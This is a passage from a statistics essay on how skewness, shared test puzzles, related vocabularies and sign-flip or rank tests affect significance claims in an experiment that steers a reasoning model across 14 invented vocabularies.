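All of these distributions are symmetric, but there is no strong reason to expect an intervention's effects to be. It might do nothing in most conditions and a lot in a few. Skewness, γ, measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is positive when the long tail is on the side of large gains.

Hall derived the effect of skewness on tests and intervals in 1988, using expansions that add successively smaller corrections to the normal approximation. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, extended one of the results to the ordinary t interval. With φ for the height of the normal curve, the probability that t falls below a value x is roughly

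Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n)

The second term is the leading error. It depends on x only through x² and φ(x), so it is the same at −2 as at 2. If γ is positive, it adds probability below −2 and takes the same amount away from above 2. A one-tailed test suffers the full error in one direction or the other. In a two-tailed test, the excess in one tail cancels the shortage in the other, and only smaller terms remain. For a 95% t interval, Owen gives the remaining error in coverage as about

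(2/n)(0.14κ − 2.12γ²)φ(1.96)

where κ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The sign on κ fits the earlier theorem, since heavy tails without skewness make the interval slightly too cautious. Skewness makes it cover too little, but the error shrinks in proportion to n instead of √n. With 14 conditions and a skewness of 0.5, the false-positive rate of a one-tailed 5% test is off by about 1.5 percentage points. A two-tailed test is off by about 0.4.

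For a more skewed example, suppose steering adds 10 points in one vocabulary out of five and nothing in the rest, so the true average gain is 2 points. The choice of puzzles adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.45, as would result from about six changed puzzles per hundred, and the skewness is then 0.93. In about 4% of studies with 14 vocabularies, none of the 14 is responsive, and in another 15% only one is. These studies have a low average and a low standard deviation, so the t-test can wrongly reject the true value of 2. Studies with many responsive vocabularies have a high average, but their standard deviation is also high, which limits the size of t.

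Subtracting 2 points everywhere shows how this affects a test against zero. Steering then usually lowers the result by 2 points and occasionally raises it by 8, so the true average is zero and every significant result is a false positive. The opposite pattern has frequent gains of 2 points and occasional losses of 8. These are approximate rates for 14 vocabularies.

| True effects, averaging zero | One-tailed 5% test for improvement | Two-tailed 5% test, either direction | Two-tailed 5% test, apparent improvement only |
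|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Usually −2, one in five +8 | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Usually +2, one in five −8 | 9% | 7% | 6% |

A one-tailed test for improvement is too cautious when an intervention produces a few large gains among many small losses. It gives too many false positives when the intervention usually helps a little but sometimes does serious damage. The last column shows that a two-tailed test offers only limited protection. Errors in the two tails offset each other in the total false positive rate, but this doesn't help a researcher who gets a significant two-tailed result and reports an improvement, because that claim depends on one tail only. When small gains are mixed with occasional serious damage, the test falsely indicates an improvement 6% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

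Kharlapenko and colleagues report each naming's best improvement over layers 20, 30, 40 and 50, which gives some indication of skewness in the steering data. With cross-naming vectors, the improvement was 11 points in the original Mystery vocabulary and between 1 and 7 in the others. With in-naming vectors, two namings gained 10 and 9 points and the rest ranged from −1 to 6. If anything, the long tail is on the side of gains, which would make the team's one-tailed tests conservative, but picking the best of four layers exaggerates gains. Even at a single layer, the sample skewness of 14 values drawn from a normal distribution has a standard error of about 0.6, so a study of this size can't distinguish symmetric effects from the ones in the example.

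### No test works without assumptions

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no better test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If a test of a mean keeps its false-positive rate to 5% for every distribution in a sufficiently broad class, such as all those with a finite variance, then its power is also at most 5% against every alternative in that class, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

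For example, suppose steering adds exactly 1 point in 39 vocabularies out of 40 and subtracts 39 points in the other, so its true average effect is zero. A study of 14 randomly chosen vocabularies misses the loss 70% of the time. Its data are then 14 gains of exactly 1 point, the same as for an intervention that always adds 1 point. A test that detects the constant gain 80% of the time must therefore give a false positive for steering at least 56% of the time. Making the loss rarer and correspondingly larger brings this minimum as close to 80% as one likes.

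Accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits how severe the disaster can be. Known bounds like this offer a way around the theorem, but they help very little with 14 conditions. If improvements could lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points, the simplest method based on bounds (Hoeffding's inequality) would require an average improvement of 65 points for one-tailed significance at the 5% level. Sharper methods exist, but the average gains in the steering study were below 2 points.

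Another option is to make an assumption about the tails of the distribution. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, models the largest and smallest observations separately, assuming that extreme values follow a standard mathematical form, and treats the average of the rest as normally distributed. In simulations, this method controlled false positives much better than existing methods when the tails were moderately heavy. However, the standard version needs at least 50 independent observations, and a more robust version needs at least 25.

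So a t-test on 14 averages relies partly on the assumption that rare, very different conditions don't dominate the true average. Researchers can't check this assumption from the 14 numbers alone. It is easier to defend for a narrow population, such as invented vocabularies in which the model doesn't recognise the puzzle, than for all the ways someone might phrase a planning problem.

### The dispute over one-tailed tests

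Skewness is a technical reason to be wary of one-tailed tests. Researchers also disagree about whether they are legitimate in the first place.

*One-tailed tests* (Hales, 2024) defends the use of one-tailed tests when researchers preregister the direction of the effect, meaning they record their prediction before seeing the data. Such a test has the same false-positive rate as a two-tailed test at the same level, and it has more power if the predicted direction is correct. The gain is substantial in a small study. With 14 conditions and a true mean improvement of half a standard deviation, a one-tailed 5% test has about 55% power, compared with 41% for a two-tailed one. Hales restricts the argument to clearly preregistered tests, so a prediction that first appears alongside the results doesn't qualify.

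Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010) argue in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* that predicting the direction of an effect is not enough to justify a one-tailed test. They want researchers to also explain in print why they would treat a large effect in the unexpected direction the same as a small, non-significant effect in the expected one. Few people who test interventions on language models could honestly do so, since anyone considering a method would want to know if it lowered accuracy by 8 points on average.

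This objection concerns what the researcher would do with a harmful result, so preregistering the direction doesn't answer it. The objection is weaker when the only decision is whether to adopt an intervention, since harm and no effect both lead to not adopting it. But papers on steering usually try to explain how a model works, and a reliable loss is as informative about that as a reliable gain.

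A simple compromise is to run the one-tailed test at 2.5%. It has the same cut-off as a two-tailed test at 5%, and Lau and Li treat the two as equivalent when they compare methods. A researcher can still state a directional hypothesis, but without getting an easier threshold. It also removes the limit of 14 conditions, because the guarantee for unequal variances holds for any number of conditions at this level. Skewness can still more than double the rate of false improvements, as in the last column of the table above.

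Using a two-tailed test lowers power from 55% to 41% in the example. That loss matters to a researcher who preregistered a direction and has no use for evidence of harm. In most other cases the two-tailed test still seems the better choice, partly because of how readers react. *One-Tailed NHST*, a teaching page from East Carolina University's psychology department, notes that readers may suspect a researcher of choosing the direction after seeing the data, especially when a result is significant with one tail but not with two. Both of the steering study's positive results at layer 20 are significant only with one tail.

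## What shared items do to the standard error

The t-test assumes that the condition averages are independent, but all 14 namings use the same 100 test puzzles. If several of those puzzles happen to respond unusually well to steering, all 14 gains partly reflect that one choice of puzzles, so they are not 14 independent confirmations.

Testing the baseline and the altered model on the same questions helps, because subtracting one score from the other cancels each question's difficulty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether an optimized model has lost accuracy, compares this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. But differences in how much the intervention helps on each question remain after subtraction, and they affect every condition's average if all conditions use the same questions.

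### Splitting the improvement into parts

Score each puzzle +1 if newly solved with steering, −1 if newly failed and 0 otherwise. The score for puzzle i in naming k is then

d_ik = μ + a_k + b_i + e_ik

- μ is the true mean improvement.
- a_k is how much more steering helps in naming k than in the average naming. Its variance is σ²_cond.
- b_i is how much more steering helps on puzzle i than on the average puzzle, whatever the naming. Its variance is σ²_item.
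- e_ik is the residual. It includes any peculiar response of one puzzle in one naming, and chance differences between runs. Its variance is σ²_res.

The last three parts average zero and are independent of each other. With K namings and n puzzles, the average for naming k is

μ + a_k + b̄ + ē_k

where ē_k is the average residual in that naming and b̄ is the average of b_i over the puzzles. b̄ has no subscript k because every naming has the same puzzles. Averaging over the namings shrinks the a's and the residuals but leaves b̄ as it was, so the true variance of the grand mean is

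σ²_cond/K + σ²_item/n + σ²_res/(Kn)

The t-test estimates this variance from the differences between condition averages. Since b̄ is the same in all of them, it drops out of every difference, and the test estimates only

σ²_cond/K + σ²_res/(Kn)

The missing item term, σ²_item/n, is the variance from the choice of puzzles. If each naming had its own puzzles, this term would be σ²_item/(Kn), and the differences between condition averages would include it.

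### A worked example

In this example, K = 14, n = 100, σ²_cond = 0.0001, σ²_item = 0.01 and σ²_res = 0.0899. The three variances sum to 0.1, which corresponds to about 10 puzzles in 100 changing outcome in each naming. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that scores on the same puzzle have in common, is 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

- Condition: 0.0001/14 = 0.0000071
- Item: 0.01/100 = 0.0001
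- Residual: 0.0899/1,400 = 0.0000642

The condition and residual terms add up to 0.0000714, whose square root is 0.0084, so the test gives a standard error of about 0.84 percentage points. All three terms add up to 0.000171, so the true standard error is 1.31 points.

The t statistic is therefore too large by a factor of 1.31/0.84 = 1.55. A one-tailed 5% test with 13 degrees of freedom has a cut-off of 1.771, but the inflated t exceeds it whenever a correctly scaled statistic would exceed 1.771/1.55 = 1.14. If all the parts are normally distributed, this happens 14% of the time when the true mean improvement is zero. A two-tailed 5% test gives a false positive 19% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 81% of the time.

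The correlation behind this is only 0.09 between any two condition averages, which is too small to detect in 14 numbers. The table shows how the standard error changes with the design when the three variances stay the same.

| Design | Standard error from the test (points) | True standard error (points) | False-positive rate, one-tailed 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 conditions, same 100 puzzles | 1.41 | 1.73 | 8% |
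| 14 conditions, same 100 puzzles | 0.84 | 1.31 | 14% |
| 50 conditions, same 100 puzzles | 0.45 | 1.10 | 25% |
| 14 conditions, same 1,000 puzzles | 0.37 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 14 conditions, a different 100 puzzles in each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 5% |

Adding conditions makes the test less reliable, because the reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true one can't fall below 1 point with these 100 puzzles. Adding puzzles helps here only because the namings differ a little in their true effects. If they didn't (σ²_cond = 0), the item and residual terms would shrink at the same rate, and the false-positive rate would stay at about 14% with any number of puzzles.

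The variances are invented, but they give the same standard error, 0.84 points, that Kharlapenko and colleagues report for in-naming vectors at layer 20. If the item variance in their study were also 0.01, the published t of 1.88 would fall to about 1.2, and the one-tailed p-value would rise from 0.042 to about 0.12. An item variance of only about 0.0009 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. The standard deviation of the b's would then be 0.03, so a typical puzzle would differ from the average by less than half a solved naming out of 14.

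The real item variance could be near zero or well above 0.01. It can't be estimated from the 14 published averages, because b̄ shifts them all equally. Estimating it requires the result for every puzzle under every naming, which is the data a mixed model uses.

Evaluations in several languages have the same structure. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Those scores had no baseline subtracted, however. Subtracting one would probably remove much of the dependence between translations, since a hard problem is hard for the model with or without an intervention.

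### How much spread the puzzles produce by themselves

Even if all the namings respond equally, chance changes in individual puzzles make the condition averages differ. If a fraction f of the puzzles changes outcome, the resulting variance is about 100f squared points, and the standard deviation is about 10√f points.

If 4% of puzzles change, the averages will have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If 10% change, it will be 3.2 points, and if 25% change, it will be 5. These figures are slightly too high when the puzzles have shared effects, because those move all the averages together. In the worked example, correcting for this lowers the standard deviation from 3.2 to 3.0.

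The standard deviations in the steering study run from 2.3 to 4.8 points. Changed results on 5 to 23 puzzles per hundred would fully account for them, and that many changes are quite possible with such long chains of reasoning. The spread between namings is therefore poor evidence that σ²_cond is large. If σ²_cond is small, most of the true uncertainty comes from the puzzles, and the t-test includes only the part that differs from one naming to the next.

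### Clark's argument

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments where every participant responds to the same words. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from Coleman. One researcher believes that people perform some task better on nouns than on verbs, and another believes the opposite. There is actually no difference. Each researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, then gives that fixed list to many participants. The first happens to pick easy nouns, and the second happens to pick easy verbs. With enough participants, both get significant results that contradict each other.

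Recruiting more people makes this worse, as taking more samples did in Hurlbert's beetle field. In the steering study, the namings correspond to the participants and the puzzles to the words. Ball and colleagues avoided the problem in their own counting experiments with GPT-4 by generating a new list for every trial and never reusing lists across conditions.

Clark, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), argued that researchers who want to generalize beyond their materials should treat words, as well as people, as a random factor. Two simpler tests each treat only one of these as random. The by-subject test averages over words to get one number per person, and its statistic is called F1. The by-item test averages over people to get one number per word, and its statistic is called F2. With two treatments, F is the square of t.

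The t-test on condition averages corresponds to F1. For F2, a researcher would average each puzzle's score over the 14 namings and run a t-test on the 100 averages. The squared standard error from that test estimates σ²_item/n + σ²_res/(Kn), which leaves out the variation between namings. In the worked example, the test would give a standard error of 1.28 points, close to the true value of 1.31, but only because the namings there hardly differ. Grouping the MGSM translations by problem similarly leaves out the variation between languages, which is a limitation if the claim is about languages in general.

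Clark's remedy combines the two statistics:

min F′ = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

A researcher compares this with an F distribution that has 1 degree of freedom in the numerator, for two treatments, and

(F1 + F2)² / (F1²/df2 + F2²/df1)

in the denominator, where df1 and df2 are the error degrees of freedom of the two tests (13 and 99 in the steering study).

For the steering design, min F′ is the squared mean improvement divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. That sum estimates

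σ²_cond/K + σ²_item/n + 2σ²_res/(Kn)

All three terms are now present, but the residual term counts twice, which makes the test too cautious. In the worked example the standard error is 1.53 points instead of 1.31, and a one-tailed 5% test gives a false positive about 3% of the time. Min F′ gets its name because it is a lower bound on another statistic, F′, which corrects for the double counting but needs the complete grid of results.

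### Applying min F′ to the layer 40 result

Of the nine published tests, only the one for cross-naming steering at layer 40 stayed significant with two tails. The published results don't include a by-puzzle test, but the net gain of 20 solved puzzles limits how large its t could have been. The maximum is t = 4.97, which occurs if 20 puzzles each had a net gain of one solution and the other 80 had no net change.

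Squaring the two t statistics gives F1 = 5.06 and F2 = 24.7. Min F′ is therefore 4.20 with about 19 degrees of freedom, and the two-tailed p-value is 0.055. Any less favourable arrangement of the gains gives a higher p-value, so no pattern of puzzle scores that fits the published totals would make this result significant in a two-tailed min F′ test.

Min F′ is a conservative test. If the puzzles had no shared effects and all the spread between namings came from the residual, the ordinary t-test would be correct, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.021, but min F′ would give about 0.06. A better analysis would estimate the three variances separately and count each one once.

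### Requiring both tests to be significant

Many researchers in psycholinguistics instead reported F1 and F2 and claimed an effect if both were significant. This rule produces too many false positives when both kinds of variation are substantial. Suppose the condition and item terms are equal and the residual is negligible. Each test then includes only half of the true variance, so with 14 conditions and 100 items each has a false-positive rate of about 12% at the one-tailed 5% level. Requiring both tests to be significant lowers this only to about 10%, because both use the same mean, and a mean that is high by chance inflates both statistics.

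Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated all these tests. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have, and requiring both to be significant did not hold the rate to its nominal level. Min F′ closely approximated F′, but both were very conservative when either source of variation was small. With neither source present, min F′ at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis only about 1% of the time.

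The choice of test can change the conclusion. In a seminar on the method, Schuurman (2011) showed an effect that was significant by subjects and marginal by items but had a min F′ p-value of 0.195.

Schuurman also summarized an objection by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who saw no justification for the two-test rule in any design. They argued that F1 is biased because items in different conditions differ in average difficulty, but that careful matching or counterbalancing removes most of that bias, so F1 is then enough.

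Every puzzle in the steering study appears both with and without steering, so the matching is perfect in this sense. But matching removes differences in difficulty, while the item term comes from differences in how much steering changes the results on each puzzle. If steering helps on a puzzle under every naming, that puzzle still raises all 14 averages, however well the baseline is matched. The objection is therefore a reason to subtract the baseline, but it doesn't solve the problem of generalizing to other puzzles.

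### When the claim concerns only these puzzles

A defender of the t-test could reply that it is valid for a narrower claim. If the researcher cares only about these 100 puzzles, the target is μ + b̄, the average effect on them across namings in general. The choice of puzzles then adds no uncertainty, and the standard error of 0.84 points is right.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has terms for this distinction. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. A model's estimated score may be nearly the same for both, but the interval for generalized accuracy also includes the uncertainty from selecting the items. Two models can therefore differ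 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*.

The NIST definitions concern one sample, the questions. The steering study has two samples, so it allows four possible claims. The standard errors below are for the worked example.

| Puzzles | Namings | Variance that counts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
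| These 100 | These 14 | Only the run-to-run part of the residual term | At most 0.80 |
| These 100 | Namings in general | Condition and residual terms | 0.84 |
| Puzzles in general | These 14 | Item and residual terms | 1.28 |
| Puzzles in general | Namings in general | All three terms | 1.31 |

The t-test on condition averages matches the claim in the second row. That claim is the natural one for some benchmarks. For example, a company might have a fixed list of 100 safety checks and want to know whether an intervention helps the model pass them under new phrasings.

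It fits the steering study less well. Holding out the test puzzles when building the vectors matters mainly because those puzzles are supposed to represent others. The team's conclusion is about how reasoning models solve problems in general, not about puzzles 200 to 300 of a generated list.

Four labelled blocks can form 73 arrangements, so if the goal fixes every block's position, there are 5,256 possible puzzles whose start and finish differ. Sampling without repeats from a finite population like this one multiplies the item term by one minus the fraction sampled. A hundred puzzles are about 2% of the population, so the item term shrinks by about 2%. It would shrink much more for a benchmark that included most of the questions of interest.

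The t-test's 14% false-positive rate applies when steering helps some puzzles and hurts others, with an average effect of zero over all puzzles. If steering has no systematic effect on any puzzle, the b's are all zero and the test keeps its 5% rate, even with shared puzzles. A significant result is therefore better evidence that steering does something systematic than that it raises accuracy on new puzzles. NIST advises evaluators to define explicitly which accuracy they are estimating, and with a crossed design that definition must include whether the items are fixed.

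### A vector built from every naming

The 14 tests have other things in common besides the puzzles. Any influence that acts on all of them adds its full variance, not a fourteenth of it, to the variance of the grand mean, and cancels out of the differences between averages just as b̄ does.

Each cross-naming vector, for example, averages over all 14 namings, including the one it steers. A fourteenth of the vector therefore comes from the naming under test, and this leakage means the result isn't a clean test of transfer to an unfamiliar vocabulary. A separate problem is that every naming receives the same vector, so all 14 improvements shift together if that vector happens to be unusually good or bad.

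A leave-one-out vector removes the leakage. The team would build 14 versions, each an average over the 13 other namings, and steer each naming with the version that excludes it. The published results suggest this would change little. In-naming vectors come entirely from the naming under test, yet they did worse than cross-naming vectors at all four layers in the team's table. If the gains came mainly from the tested naming's own contribution, in-naming vectors should have done better.

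Leaving a different naming out of the vector each time barely reduces the dependence caused by sharing it. Each of the 14 versions combines 13 namings, and any two versions have 12 of them in common. If the namings contribute independent errors of equal size, the errors in any two versions have a correlation of 12/13, or about 0.92.

Whether that matters depends again on the claim. If the claim is that one particular vector works, the vector is fixed and its quirks are part of the effect. The team could build it from seven namings and run the t-test on the other seven, which would leave the test with seven fewer degrees of freedom. If the claim is that this way of building vectors works, the team needs several vectors from separate sets of namings, and each vector is closer to being one observation.

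### Vocabularies with related meanings

Some of the namings resemble each other. By the team's descriptions, three have mystical themes, three are about growing things and two are about communication. If steering works similarly in similar vocabularies, the 14 averages contain fewer than 14 independent pieces of information.

Comparing each naming's best gain over layers 20 to 50 gives a rough check for clustering by theme. With cross-naming vectors, the mystical namings gained 5, 6 and 4 points, the growing ones 3, 4 and 5, and the communication ones 1 and 2. The standard deviation within themes is about 1 point, compared with 2.7 over all 14 namings, which looks like strong clustering. But with in-naming vectors, the growing namings gained 2, 2 and 9 points and the communication ones −1 and 6, so the themes explain nothing there. We can't tell from eight namings, grouped after the results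 were known, whether gains cluster by theme.

An analysis can handle this kind of dependence if the researcher can identify the groups. Averaging within each theme and treating each of the other six namings as its own group leaves nine observations. The t-test then allows for any dependence within a theme, and its two-tailed cut-off rises only from 2.16 to 2.31. Leave-one-out vectors would not help because the vocabularies themselves are similar, so leaving out one mystical naming still leaves two others like it in the average.

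### One author and one model

Claude wrote 13 of the 14 tested vocabularies, and the other is the original Mystery vocabulary. "Whisper", "harvest" and "decode" each appear as an action in two vocabularies. Three repeats among 52 action words is about what one would expect from random draws out of a pool of roughly 400 equally likely verbs, far fewer than English has. Three repeats are too few for a precise estimate, but Claude probably drew from a narrow pool.

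Repeated words don't make the t-test wrong for vocabularies that Claude would write in response to the same request, because samples from a small pool normally contain repeats. But the researchers don't say whether they requested each vocabulary separately, and vocabularies written in one long list could depend on the ones before them. For a claim about vocabularies in general, the sample has only one author, Claude. If vocabularies by people or other models respond less to steering, no analysis of these 14 averages could show it.

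The same is true of the model being steered. QwQ-32B may respond to these vectors more or less than other reasoning models do, and any such difference affects all 14 improvements. Estimating how much the effect varies between models requires at least two models. With only one, the data can't separate the average effect across models from this model's deviation from it, whatever the researcher does with the namings and puzzles.

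In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends averaging within groups when the claim is about the group average, which supports the steering team's basic approach. Lin also asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance and to limit their conclusions to the models they tested. Lin describes results from validating a language model as a research tool as "model-specific by default".

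Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on one model. They found that internal representations of the same action converge across namings in several other models, which makes it more plausible that steering would work there too. Their closest test of this was an attempt to steer QwQ's base model, which lacks reasoning training, using the reasoning model's own working. They saw no noticeable improvement and attributed this to the base model breaking down over such long texts.

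## Sign-flip tests and bootstraps for a few conditions

A researcher who doubts that condition averages follow a normal distribution can build the reference distribution from the data instead. Sign-flip tests do this by reversing the signs of the observed improvements, and bootstraps do it by randomly resampling the observed scores. But if the conditions share puzzles, both methods still leave out the item variance when applied only to condition averages, just as the t-test does.

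### How the sign-flip test works

Suppose steering has no effect on average, and each condition's improvement is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size, so +6 is as likely as −6. With n independent conditions, there are then 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns that give an average at least as large as the observed one.

For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose the team with five vocabularies adds a sixth vocabulary of legal words, and steering lowers accuracy on it by 2 points. The six improvements are then 9, 1, 6, 4, 0 and −2 points, which add up to 18.

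1. Keep the sizes (9, 1, 6, 4, 0 and 2) and drop the signs.
2. List all 2⁶ = 64 ways of giving each size a plus or a minus.
3. Add up the six numbers in each pattern.
4. Count the patterns with a total of 18 or more, and divide by 64.

When every sign is plus, the total is 22. Each minus sign lowers it by twice that condition's size, so the total stays at 18 or more only in the six patterns where the sizes with minus signs add up to 2 or less.

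| Conditions with a minus sign | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Nonsense syllables (0) | 22 |
| Sailing words (1) | 20 |
| Sailing words and nonsense syllables | 20 |
| Legal words (2), as observed | 18 |
| Legal words and nonsense syllables | 18 |

The one-tailed p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. Another six patterns have totals of −18 or less, so the two-tailed p-value is 0.19. A t-test on the same six numbers gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.067 and a two-tailed p-value of 0.13. Comparing t statistics instead of totals would not change the sign-flip p-values, because flipping signs doesn't change the sum of squares, so t increases whenever the total does.

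The pattern with every sign positive always has the largest total, so a two-tailed p-value for n conditions can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) points out. This minimum is 0.0625 for five conditions, 0.031 for six and 0.00012 for 14, so five conditions can't give a significant result in a two-tailed 5% test, however large the gains. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models can report about themselves, faces this limit in comparisons with only five or six observations and relies on bootstrap intervals there. Those intervals are a doubtful solution because they tend to be too narrow in small samples. For that reason, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) treats the same kind of interval as only descriptive with eight observations.

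Fourteen conditions give 16,384 sign patterns, which a computer can list in well under a second. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents configure software environments, has 14 families of related tasks and flips the sign of a whole family at a time. When it compares Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 patterns give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 0.0015. In the comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 patterns do, and the p-value is 0.59.

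For much larger samples, researchers test a random selection of sign patterns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) draws 10,000 and adds one to both the count of extreme patterns and the number of draws. Without this adjustment, the p-value could be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can support.

The sign-flip test needs the change in each condition, but the steering study's table of t-tests has only means and standard errors. For cross-naming vectors at layer 40, the 14 changes sum to 20 and their squares sum to 102, which many sets of whole numbers satisfy. If the changes were 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, the two-tailed sign-flip p-value would be 0.057. If they were one 9, three 2s, seven 1s, one 0 and two −1s, it would be 0.012. The t-test gives 0.042 for both sets. Publishing the 14 changes would take one line and let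 readers run either test.

### What symmetry buys

The sign-flip test is exact if the improvements are independent and each is distributed symmetrically about zero under the null hypothesis. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) explain why in *Randomization Inference*. Under these assumptions, flipping any set of signs gives data that were just as likely as the observed data. The observed total is therefore effectively a random draw from the list of totals, and it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

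The sign-flip test is valid in some cases where the t-test fails. In the earlier example where exactly three of 14 namings change, the one-tailed t-test's false-positive rate was 12.5% instead of 5%. The sign-flip test gives no false positives there, because even three gains out of three have a p-value of 1/8, which is above the 5% threshold. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the test for a similar reason. Its differences in correctness between versions of a coding assistant are bounded and often tied, so they can't be normally distributed, but their distribution can still be symmetric.

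Skewed effects break the guarantee, but with many conditions this hardly matters for a test of the mean. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the false-positive rate approaches its nominal level without symmetry as the number of conditions grows, provided the variance is finite, and that the test has almost as much power as the t-test when the data are normal. However, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that symmetry is still necessary when the number of groups is fixed, however much data each contains. Testing 10,000 puzzles per naming, for example, would not make 14 skewed effects symmetric.

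### Signs, ranks and Demšar's advice

Two older tests use less of the information in each improvement. The sign test counts gains and losses and ignores their sizes. If gains and losses are equally likely, the number of gains is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the improvements by size, ignoring signs, then adds up the ranks of the gains (R+) and of the losses (R−). It is a sign-flip test on ranks, so a gain of 60 points counts no more than a gain of 20 if each is the largest change in its own study.

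*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) made an influential case for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in machine learning. Its worked example compares tuned and untuned versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The tuned version did better on ten, worse on two and the same on two. Its gains ranged from 0.005 to 0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale, and its losses were 0.005 and 0.008. The rank sums are R+ = 93 and R− = 12. For 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for two-tailed significance at the 5% level, so the tuned version is significantly better.

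His published differences are enough to run all four tests.

| Test on Demšar's 14 differences | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|
| t-test | 0.014 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | 0.007 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.009 |
| Sign test, ties split evenly | 0.057 |
| Sign test, ties dropped | 0.039 |

Demšar splits the two ties evenly to get 11 wins out of 14, which his table of critical values lists as significant at the 5% level. The exact p-value is 0.057, so the cut-off should be 12. His table seems to follow the normal approximation, which is too lenient here. It also lists five wins out of five as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.0625.

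He makes three objections to the t-test. Differences in accuracy may not be comparable between unrelated datasets, so their average may mean little. The test requires normality when the sample is small, but a small sample has too little data to check for it. One outlier can also inflate the standard deviation enough to hide a consistent gain. He then drew ten datasets at random from a collection of 40, compared pairs of algorithms on them, and repeated this a thousand times. The Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values than the t-test and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost every comparison. He concluded that real results violate the t-test's assumptions, and recommended the Wilcoxon test unless there are many datasets or good reasons to expect normality.

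Demšar's first objection is weak for the 14 namings because they are versions of one puzzle scored on one scale, and he exempts sets of related problems. His experiment shows only that the Wilcoxon test rejects the null hypothesis more often, not that it is right more often, since nobody knows the true answer for real datasets. He acknowledges this and notes that the tests measure different things.

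That difference can be large. Suppose steering adds exactly 2 points in 80% of vocabularies and subtracts 8 in the other 20%, so its true average effect is zero. The last column below shows how often a two-tailed 5% test on 14 randomly chosen vocabularies would significantly favour steering.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conditions needed to match a t-test with 100, for normal data | Significant "improvements" when the mean is zero |
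|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Mean is zero, data near normal | 100 | 4% |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | Symmetric about zero (in large samples, mean is zero) | About 100 | 4% |
| Wilcoxon | Symmetric about zero | About 105 | 20% |
| Sign test | Median is zero | About 157 | 45% |

Steering does help in most vocabularies, and the median effect is +2, so the sign test's 45% isn't an error for a test of the median. The sign test suits a researcher who wants to claim that steering usually helps, and it doesn't require symmetry. A claim that steering raises average accuracy needs a test of the mean. Wilcoxon fits neither claim well because, without symmetry, it tests neither the mean nor the median. Its insensitivity to outliers is useful when an outlier is a fluke, but it's a drawback if steering does real damage in that vocabulary.

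### Flipping signs when conditions share puzzles

All these tests assume independent observations. Demšar states this assumption, and it is reasonable for his collection, where the data on wines and breast cancer have no cases in common. It is less reasonable for the 14 namings because they all use the same 100 puzzles.

In the extreme case, steering works equally well in every naming, there is no other noise, and the 100 puzzles happen to include a few too many that respond well. All 14 improvements are the same positive number. Only two of the 16,384 sign patterns give a total that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.00012. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test give the same p-value. But a different set of 100 puzzles might have produced 14 equal losses.

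The sign-flip test fails because the sign patterns are no longer equally likely. In the earlier worked example, the conditions share puzzles, so any two condition averages have a correlation of 0.09. Flipping the sign of one average changes the correlation to −0.09, which the real experiment cannot produce. The flipped totals therefore vary too little, and a one-tailed 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 14%, as the t-test does.

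*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* gives a more general requirement, that flipping the signs of any of the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The observations needn't be independent. The requirement holds if swapping the steered and unsteered results within any condition wouldn't change the probabilities, as would be true if steering had no systematic effect on any puzzle. As with the t-test, a significant result is therefore better evidence of some systematic effect than of higher accuracy on new puzzles.

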